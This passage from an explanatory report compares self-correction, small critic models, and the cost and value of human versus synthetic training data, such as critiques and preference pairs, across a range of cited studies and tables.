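The Gemini model was Gemini 3 Pro on the first two tests and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the third. On the logic problems, a model can check each condition in turn, and no model changed more than 2.1 percent of its answers from right to wrong. Across the BBEH tasks, self-correction also tended to help more where answers were easier to check.

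Gemini gained less because it had fewer errors left to correct, and perhaps because it already checks its work while reasoning. On Humanity's Last Exam, it still got most questions wrong, but revision hardly helped. Judging from the percentages, there were 161 questions, and revision corrected 17 wrong answers but made 15 correct ones wrong. This is what one would expect if the model can't recognise most of its remaining mistakes.

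Revision can also make answers worse when they aren't simply right or wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 played Codenames, a game in which one player gives a one-word clue to a set of target words. The model replaced its first clue in about 99 percent of turns, and its score fell.

Stav and colleagues did not test whether the extra computing would have done more good if the model had used it for new attempts. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, made that comparison with Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems. For each method, he counted every token the model wrote, then calculated how accurate it would have been if it had written the same number of tokens in independent attempts and chosen the most common answer. These are the results for the largest model on 150 questions from MATH-500:

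| Method | Tokens written | Accuracy | Vote at the same cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 543 | 66.7% | 67.9% |
| Three rounds of self-critique and rewriting | 2,627 | 66.7% | 73.0% |
| Three rounds of reflecting and trying again | 3,206 | 63.3% | 73.5% |
| Eight answers, model picks the best | 4,335 | 71.3% | 73.7% |

Self-critique used nearly five times as many tokens as a single answer and was no more accurate. In the study's 36 comparisons, no method was reliably better than voting with the same number of tokens, and in ten the method was reliably worse. Self-critique would look even worse if the counts included the text that models read, because the model has to read the earlier answer and critique before each rewrite.

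Larger models were better at choosing among their answers but not at rewriting them. When choosing from eight answers to each MATH-500 question, the 3-billion-parameter model was 17.3 points less accurate than a vote over the same answers. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the difference was 1.3 points, which could be due to chance. In a version of the experiment that let the smallest model decide whether to try again, it judged all its answers correct and never tried again.

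These results apply to small models without special training as critics, and to questions with a single answer. Voting doesn't work for essays or long programs, because no two attempts are identical. Small reasoning models also have difficulty correcting themselves. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) found that beyond a certain point, their accuracy falls as they spend longer doing so.

In *Process Supervision via Verbal Critique Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), a supervising model critiques individual steps of another model's reasoning. This beat a vote over five attempts by 5.0 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and by 8.3 points on LiveCodeBench. It also beat the same supervisor's critiques of whole answers, so pointing out an error at the step where it occurs seems to help.

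The comparison favored the supervisor, because the reported scores use the number of rounds that worked best on each test. The voting method also had no supervising model, so some of the supervisor's advantage may come from knowledge that the answering model lacked. None of these experiments used the strongest models of late 2026, and the small gains for Gemini suggest that self-critique would help those models little on tasks where mistakes are hard to check.

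### Small critics for larger models

A developer could save money if a small critic could improve a much larger model. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* without training either model. A 3.8-billion-parameter model criticised a 14-billion-parameter model's answers on GPQA and on IFEval, which checks whether answers follow precise instructions. A 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning model criticised an 8-billion-parameter model's answers to 60 AIME mathematics problems.

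The small critics usually raised the large models' scores. On AIME, for example, the larger model solved 75.0 percent of the problems with the critic's help and 71.7 percent alone, although the critic could solve only 40.0 percent. That is a difference of two problems. The larger model also wrote two answers when it had a critic, so a fairer comparison gives it two independent attempts. The table below applies this to the published results, and counts a question as solved if any of the final answers is right:

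| Test | Answers written by the large model | Independent attempts | Drafts revised with a small critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 2 | 62.1% | 52.0% |
| GPQA | 16 | 83.8% | 86.4% |
| IFEval | 2 | 68.0% | 72.1% |
| IFEval | 16 | 77.8% | 88.1% |
| AIME | 2 | 81.7% | 75.0% |
| AIME | 16 | 86.7% | 85.0% |

The critic clearly helped with following instructions. On mathematics, independent attempts did slightly better than using the critic, and on the science questions the result depended on the number of attempts. Reaching these scores in practice requires a way to identify the right answer among several, so they overstate what a product without a verifier would achieve. On multiple-choice questions, a model that changes its answer more often also has more chances to pick the right option by luck.

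Even on IFEval, the content of the critiques may not explain most of the gain. Jin and colleagues took critiques that had led the model to change a right answer to a wrong one and reused them for its other answers. With 16 answers revised this way, the model still solved 88.0 percent of the tasks, compared with 90.8 percent with the usual critiques and 77.8 percent for 16 answers without revision. Rereading the instructions alone may have produced much of the improvement, but the study did not test revision without a critique.

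Jin and colleagues also trained larger models to answer as if they had seen a helpful critique. They kept a critique only if it led to a correct revision and passed a check for relevance, so the method still needs a way to tell which answers are correct. The 14-billion-parameter model's average score on IFEval rose from 61.6 to 68.7 percent. On science questions, a 4-billion-parameter model's score rose from 38.2 to 42.7 percent during training but fell to 39.3 percent by the end.

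Training a critic to improve revisions may make it more useful. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, critics rewarded for better revisions improved answers from Llama-3-70B more than direct refinement did, while critics trained by a rival method helped less than direct refinement. Stronger answering models also followed the critiques better, which partly offsets the subtler faults in their answers.

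In the HelpSteer3 experiments, Wang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter critic and editor on the same human data, and the pair lowered Nemotron's Arena Hard score from 85.0 to 83.9. The 70-billion-parameter versions, also without reinforcement learning, raised it to 86.4. But the small pair also rewrote the answers, so it may have replaced good passages with worse ones. Polezhaev and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter critic, which helped the much larger Kimi K3, only gave advice and left the rest of the work to Kimi K3. A developer who wants to save money with a small critic should therefore leave the rewriting to the larger model.

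## What the same budget buys from people and from models

The human critiques in HelpSteer3 slightly improved a strong 70-billion-parameter model, but a developer with a fixed budget also has to consider what the same money would buy from models. The case for synthetic data depends on four premises:

- A synthetic example costs less than a human one.
- It improves the model as much.
- Buying more examples keeps improving the model.
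- The price leaves out no expensive human work.

Examples from models usually cost much less than examples from people. The savings can make up for lower quality, but not if the examples no longer improve the model.

### The difference in price

Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues (2026), in *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, compared the cost of having people and models do the same labelling task. For each sentence in a set of German restaurant reviews, annotators recorded which aspects of the restaurant the reviewer judged, and how favourably. Having three crowdworkers label a sentence cost £0.41. The saving from using a model instead depends heavily on which one is used. The researchers estimated that an open model on their own hardware would cost at most $0.0025 per sentence, while GPT-5.2 Pro, an expensive commercial model, would cost about $0.36.

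Banerjee and colleagues used only open models, and their synthetic preference pairs cost $0.0102 each for helpfulness and $0.0194 for summarisation. They assumed that a human preference pair costs $1.30, a figure from an earlier project in which crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful answers from a model. Those workers earned at least $60,000 for 39,000 to 45,000 conversations, or roughly $1.30 to $1.55 per conversation.

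The synthetic pairs could have been cheaper still. For helpfulness, generating the text cost $15.56, and having a judge model vote 32 times on each pair cost $1,052.67. With a single vote per pair, all of the roughly 105,000 pairs would have cost around $48, or $0.0005 each. On average, single votes matched the majority 92 percent of the time, so the other 31 votes changed roughly 8 percent of the labels, at about 12 cents per changed label. It is unclear whether the models would have been worse without the extra votes.

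### A fixed budget spent both ways

Banerjee and colleagues trained three open models on human or synthetic pairs bought with the same amount of money. The models were Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, which have 7 to 8 billion parameters. At the prices above, each budget buys roughly:

| Budget | Human pairs | Synthetic pairs, helpfulness | Synthetic pairs, summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
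| $100 | 76 | 9,800 | 5,200 |
| $400 | 307 | 39,200 | 20,600 |
| $1,000 | 769 | 98,000 | 51,500 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | Not tested | Not tested |

The human pairs came from existing datasets, including HelpSteer3 for helpfulness and a set of rated Reddit summaries. To make the synthetic pairs, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote both the user and assistant turns, with a different persona for each conversation, and two versions of the final answer. A 32-billion-parameter model chose between the two versions. Another judge model compared each trained model's answers to 2,048 test prompts against reference answers. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which this judge preferred the trained model's answer.

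On helpfulness, synthetic data produced most of its improvement within the first few hundred dollars. HelpSteer3 barely changed the models at any budget up to $1,000. At $13,000, it beat the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen but not for Olmo.

On summarisation, even $13,000 worth of human pairs did not match the best synthetic result for any of the three models. Llama's win rate reached 59 percent with human data and 72 percent with synthetic data.

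Small amounts of human data made Qwen worse at summarising. Its win rate fell from 41 percent before training to 20 percent after training on 230 human pairs, and did not recover until about 6,000 pairs, which would cost $7,800. With 12,000 pairs it reached 53 percent, still below what a few hundred dollars of synthetic data achieved. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that a small dataset disrupted an ability the model already had. The other two models could hardly summarise before training, so there was little for a small dataset to disrupt.

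Splitting $13,000 between the two sources generally didn't help either. The researchers spent 95 to 99 percent on human data, but synthetic pairs are so cheap that they still outnumbered the human ones. At 99 percent, the budget buys 9,900 human pairs and about 12,700 synthetic ones. On summaries, Llama's win rate with mixed data was 52 to 56 percent, lower than with either source alone.

### How far the result can be trusted

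The human price is the most obvious weakness, but only a very large error in it would change the main finding. Banerjee and colleagues tried prices from $1.00 to $1.60 and reached the same conclusions. In Scheurer and colleagues' project, choosing the better of two summaries took about a minute, which would cost 20 cents at $12 an hour. At that price, 10,000 pairs would cost about $2,000, still several times the cost of the synthetic data that gave a better result. HelpSteer3's pairs probably cost more than $1.30 each, because several people compared each pair and the texts are long.

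The judge is a more serious concern, especially for summaries. Two of the researchers checked 50 comparisons for each task. On helpfulness, they agreed with each other 80 percent of the time and with the judge 72 and 76 percent of the time. On summaries, they agreed with each other only 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The judge agreed with them at least as often, but nobody can say with much confidence which summaries were better. A language model had also chosen the preferred answers in the synthetic data, so a preference shared by that model and the judge could have favoured that data.

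The synthetic conversations also resembled the test. The model that wrote them was given a sample conversation from the dataset that supplied the helpfulness test, and a filter matched the conversations' lengths to that dataset. But real human pairs from the same dataset did worse than HelpSteer3, so similarity to the test can't fully explain the result. The judge doesn't seem to have simply rewarded longer answers either, since models trained on synthetic data averaged 82 tokens on helpfulness prompts, compared with 288 for those trained on HelpSteer3.

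The budgets cover the data but not the training. At $1,000, the synthetic helpfulness set has 128 times as many examples as the human one, so training on it takes longer even though its conversations are shorter. The experiments used about 9,650 GPU-hours in total.

HelpSteer3 also contains written critiques, but Banerjee and colleagues trained only on its preference pairs. The synthetic pairs did not include refinements, because the model wrote the two answers independently. The study is good evidence about labels for small models, but its results may not apply to critiques that explain what is wrong with a program. Such a critique costs much more than a label and contains much more information.

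### When more synthetic data stops helping

For every model in the study, the benefit of synthetic data levelled off or fell before the budget reached $1,000. Olmo's win rate on helpfulness dropped from 87.6 to 79.4 percent at the highest synthetic budget. Every example came from the same small generator and the same judge, so later purchases probably added little new. A stronger generator might raise the limit.

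The share of Olmo's answers that stopped mid-sentence also rose from 5.5 to 17.5 percent as its win rate fell. Counting unfinished answers costs almost nothing, so Banerjee and colleagues recommend checking this share during training and running a full evaluation if it rises sharply. A steady share doesn't prove that more training is safe, and the measure works poorly when the training texts often lack a final full stop.

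HelpSteer3 needed a much larger budget but kept improving the models as the dataset grew. Another human source, the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, made all three models less helpful. It infers preferences from the scores of Reddit comments, but Reddit users were never asked to judge helpfulness, and they reward jokes and early comments as well as useful advice. Stricter filtering did not solve the problem, so developers have reason to test a sample of any human dataset before paying for all of it.

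### Which synthetic examples improve a model

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues found human-written critiques substantially more helpful than those from their best model. By 2024, readers preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those written by OpenAI's contractors. But readers' opinions of a critique do not show how much a model learns from it.

The restaurant-review study trained models on labels from different sources. The source made little difference in the easier version of the task, which asked only for the aspect and the sentiment. The harder version also required annotators to mark the exact words that named the aspect. On that version, a fine-tuned Llama model scored 71.5 out of 100 after training on an expert's labels, 69.3 on students' labels, 66.2 on model-generated labels and 65.5 on crowdworkers' labels. Cheap synthetic labels were a reasonable substitute for crowdworkers' labels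 but not for an expert's. The expert had started from existing labels, so labeling from scratch would have taken longer than it did in this project.

In *RMBoost*, Shen, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested synthetic data for training reward models. In the usual method, a model writes two answers independently, and a model then labels which is better, sometimes wrongly. With RMBoost, the label is chosen first. A model writes one answer, then rewrites it to be better or worse in specified ways, such as relevance or completeness. When the rewrite is meant to be better, this is a form of direct refinement. Choosing the label first avoids many labelling errors, but the rewritten answers may differ from those a model would normally produce.

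The table shows how often three reward models agreed with human preferences. "Judged pairs" are pairs made by the usual method:

| Reward model and task | Human data only | RMBoost only | Human data and judged pairs | Human data and RMBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Nano-1, questions | 63.7% | 61.3% | 61.3% | 68.0% |
| Gemini Nano-1, summaries | 74.6% | 71.5% | 73.8% | 77.3% |
| Gemini Nano-2, questions | 67.6% | 60.6% | 65.2% | 68.4% |
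| Gemini Nano-2, summaries | 80.5% | 73.4% | 79.7% | 82.8% |
| PaLM 2-XXS, questions | 70.3% | 64.1% | 64.1% | 75.0% |
| PaLM 2-XXS, summaries | 71.5% | 66.8% | 70.3% | 72.7% |

Human data alone beat synthetic data alone every time, but the human data had an advantage because the test questions came from the same datasets. The original labels also did better on a third dataset in the study, UltraFeedback, but a language model had supplied those labels.

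Adding RMBoost's pairs to the human data always helped the reward model, while adding pairs of independently written answers labelled by a model always made it less accurate. This may explain why mixing failed for Banerjee and colleagues, who used the second kind of pair. The two studies also differ in that Shen and colleagues trained reward models, used a much larger generator and did not match the budgets. Still, their results are a reason to try deliberate rewrites before giving up on mixed data.

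*A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way* (2024) estimates how many extra synthetic examples would match the gain from adding 200 human examples to a synthetic training set. For WANLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the estimate was more than 17,000, or at least 85 for each human example. For FairyTaleQA, a set of questions about stories, it was about 200,000, or 1,000 for each human example.

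The FairyTaleQA figure is an extrapolation, and the paper warns against taking such numbers literally. It suggests that human data may allow performance that synthetic data alone can't reach. The result seems to conflict with the failed mixtures of human and synthetic preference pairs, but it comes from different tasks, where each question has a correct answer.

### When a critique replaces preference pairs

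Written critiques can also make existing human labels more useful. Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, started with 5,000 human-labelled preference pairs. A language model wrote a short critique of each answer, and the reward model then scored the answer with both the answer and its critique as input.

A reward model trained on 5,000 preference pairs with critiques by GPT-4 Turbo was more accurate overall than one trained on 200,000 pairs without critiques. Ye and colleagues summarise this as one good critique being worth about 40 preference pairs, though the comparison is between one pair with two critiques and 40 pairs without any. With critiques by Command R+, a weaker model, 5,000 pairs gave the same accuracy as about 90,000 pairs without critiques, a ratio of 18.

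At $1.30 each, 195,000 more human pairs would cost $253,500. Writing 10,000 critiques would cost $100 at a hypothetical one cent each. But the finished reward model also needs a critique of every answer it scores, so using it to score a million rollouts during reinforcement learning would add $10,000.

The exchange rate of 40 is based on an average over several kinds of test. Critiques helped most with reasoning and trick questions. On ordinary chat, accuracy was only 38 percent with 5,000 pairs and GPT-4 Turbo's critiques but reached 91 percent with 10,000 pairs, so money was better spent on more labels there.

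The benefit also depended on the models. Critiques from a small Llama model lowered one reward model's accuracy on several tests. GPT-4 Turbo's critiques lowered accuracy on four of five tests for another reward model, which started from a version of Command R already trained on many human preferences. The advantage of Command R+ critiques had largely disappeared by 200,000 pairs. Ye and colleagues did not train an answering model with any of these reward models, so the better scores may not lead to equally large improvements in a model's answers.

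### Human work behind the synthetic price

The critiques in that experiment were synthetic, but the 5,000 labels were human. Banerjee and colleagues also relied on earlier human work, because their generator imitated human conversations. A developer who can get this material for free is right to leave it out of the budget, as with the hidden inputs described earlier. The fourth premise fails only when someone has to pay for new work.

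Human review of a model's critiques can cost far more than generating them, as CriticEval's accounts show. For a new task with about 400 examples, Lan and colleagues spent $3.09 on critiques by GPT-4 and $303.53 on people to check and revise them. That is less than one cent per example for the model and 76 cents for the people, who earned only $5.69 an hour. At $40 an hour, the human work would have cost over $5 per example.

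Starting from a draft still saved time, since human checking took eight minutes per example, compared with an estimated 22 minutes to write a critique from scratch. For data that must be as reliable as a benchmark's references, a more realistic estimate of the saving is therefore about two thirds of the labour, far less than the token prices suggest.

### The break-even point

A developer should spend the next dollar on whichever source improves the model more. Human critiques are the better purchase if

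(gain from one more critique ÷ price of a critique) > (gain from one more synthetic example ÷ price of a synthetic example)

At the earlier illustrative prices of $33 for a human critique of code and $0.008 for a synthetic example, one critique has to improve the model as much as about 4,000 synthetic examples. This number changes a great deal with the task and with how carefully the developer filters the synthetic data:

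| Human critique | Synthetic example | Synthetic examples for the price of one critique |
|---|---|---|
| Code, $33 | One judgement, $0.008 | 4,100 |
| Code, $33 | 32 judgements, $0.066 | 500 |
| Code, $33 | Hard problems with a 1 percent acceptance rate, $0.20 | 165 |
| Short summary, $2 | One judgement, $0.008 | 250 |

*A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way* reported ratios of 85 and 1,000. If they applied here, synthetic data would be the better purchase at a price ratio of 4,100, but at 250 the choice would depend on the task. They may well not apply, because the paper's examples were not critiques. A critique of code could be worth more, especially if it identifies a type of mistake that the generator never detects. No published experiment has measured the ratio for critiques.

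When more synthetic examples would add nothing, human critiques are the better purchase even if they help only a little. Suppose a developer has bought 100,000 synthetic examples for $800 and sees no further improvement. Another $3,300 would buy either 412,500 more examples or 100 human critiques.

However, 100 critiques may be too few to help. Qwen needed thousands of human preference pairs just to regain its initial performance. But Chen and colleagues improved a small programming model with 122 critiques, though it had not first learned from a large synthetic dataset. The developer could start with a few dozen critiques, check whether they reveal faults that the synthetic critiques miss, and buy more only if they do.

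### Paying people to check only doubtful items

People can also work on the part of a synthetic dataset where mistakes are most likely. Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *ACT as Human*, divide the work into three steps. One model labels every item, a second estimates the probability that each label is wrong, and people check the most suspicious ones. The researchers then trained small models on the corrected data and measured their accuracy:

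| Dataset | Share checked by people | Human labels only | Model labels only | Selective checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 11.5% | 88.7% | 81.6% | 88.0% |
| Clothing | 21.8% | 93.0% | 82.9% | 89.7% |
| Car models | 9.6% | 87.9% | 83.7% | 86.2% |
| Emotion in tweets | 18.0% | 81.8% | 79.0% | 81.4% |
| Irony in tweets | 33.8% | 70.2% | 60.7% | 68.5% |
| Questions about medical scans | 30.2% | 67.8% | 61.0% | 67.7% |

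The last column gives the better of two versions of the method. Selective checking came within two percentage points of fully human labels on five of the six datasets, while people checked only 10 to 34 percent of the items.

How the training uses the corrections can matter as much as the number of them. For each item, the method calculates a training loss, which measures how far the trained model's prediction is from the label:

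loss from the model's label + (loss from the correct label − loss from the model's label) × d ÷ p

Here d is 1 if a person checked the item and 0 otherwise, and p is the probability that it would be checked. Dividing by p lets one checked item stand in for similar items that nobody checked. A checked item that had a 2 percent chance of selection counts 50 times, so a few unlikely selections can dominate the training. With one way of setting these probabilities, accuracy on car models fell to 11.5 percent. Lin and colleagues recommend checking every item above a threshold of suspicion, which makes p equal to 1 for each checked item.

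They set the amount of human checking equal to the model's actual error rate, which a developer would have to estimate from a labelled sample. They also tested only tasks with a fixed set of answers, such as labelling photographs. Errors in critiques are harder to predict and correct, because a critique can be partly right or miss the main fault.

Keita, Diarra and colleagues (2025) applied selective checking to longer texts in *InstructLR*. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to write 50,000 pairs of instructions and answers in Zarma, a West African language. A second model compared the drafts with grammar rules and examples of good Zarma. It accepted 42,902 without changes, corrected 2,535 and marked 4,563 for human attention. Native speakers checked the corrected and marked drafts.

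Keita and colleagues estimate that having people check everything would cost $20,045 and that their method would cost $2,445, a saving of 88 percent. The estimate assumes that people check 6,000 pairs at $0.40 each. The Zarma project had 7,098 pairs, which would raise the method's cost to about $2,880 and reduce the saving to 86 percent. These are calculated prices, because volunteers checked the Zarma text.

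Most of the saving comes from the 42,902 drafts that nobody checked, so the saving depends on how many errors remain in them. Native speakers found problems in about 28 percent of sampled unfiltered drafts in Bambara and about 18 percent in Fulfulde, two other West African languages. The Zarma checker flagged or changed 14 percent. If Zarma drafts were as faulty as the Bambara ones, about half the faulty drafts would have passed without review. The checks covered grammar and fluency but not facts. Even so, native speakers preferred answers from a Zarma model trained on this data to those from a model trained on machine-translated data in 78 percent of comparisons. The study did not include a model trained on fully checked data.

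Having people check even a fraction of the synthetic critiques would take up most of the budget. If people check 15 percent of 10,000 examples, at three minutes each and $40 an hour, the labour costs $3,000, while generating all 10,000 costs about $80. Checking raises the average cost per example from $0.008 to $0.31, so a $33 human critique costs as much as 107 synthetic examples instead of 4,100.

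Human critiques can also guide a model on examples that people never critiqued. *EnGRICH*, the judge-training method described earlier, used human critiques for only 12,000 of its 60,000 preference pairs. The resulting judge beat those trained by competing methods on seven tests. The method also used a commercial model to prepare the critiques for training. The paper gives no prices, but if the critiques were the main expense, collecting them for only a fifth of the pairs would save most of the cost.

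### Comparing all three methods

No published study appears to have priced human critiques, a trained critic and synthetic refinements for the same task. The earlier illustrative prices show what a developer could buy with $10,000:

| Method | Assumed price | What $10,000 buys |
|---|---|---|
| People write critiques of code | $33 each | 300 critiques |
| People rate critiques of code with inserted bugs | $13 each | 770 rated critiques |
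| A critic learns from whether answers improve | $2.50 per GPU-hour | 4,000 GPU-hours |
| Models write answers, critiques and refinements | $0.008 each | 1.25 million examples |

Ranking these quantities requires training an answering model or a critic with each and testing the results. The third row is especially hard to compare because its value depends on how the developer uses the computing. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, for example, used four critiques of each answer, five refinements per critique and 40 comparisons between answers. It also found that two critiques with one refinement each, which need only four comparisons, gave slightly worse results.

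A fair test would also include the cost of running the critic. *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) measured this for agents that repair software. The agent and critic together cost $0.03 to $0.04 per task with a trained 8-billion-parameter critic, compared with $0.17 to $0.27 with Claude Opus 4.6 as the critic. Over a million tasks, the small critic would save at least $130,000, which could pay for a lot of training data. With the small critic, one agent solved 25.2 percent of its tasks, up from 20.0 percent without any critic. It also needed fewer steps, so the two models together cost less per task than the agent alone.
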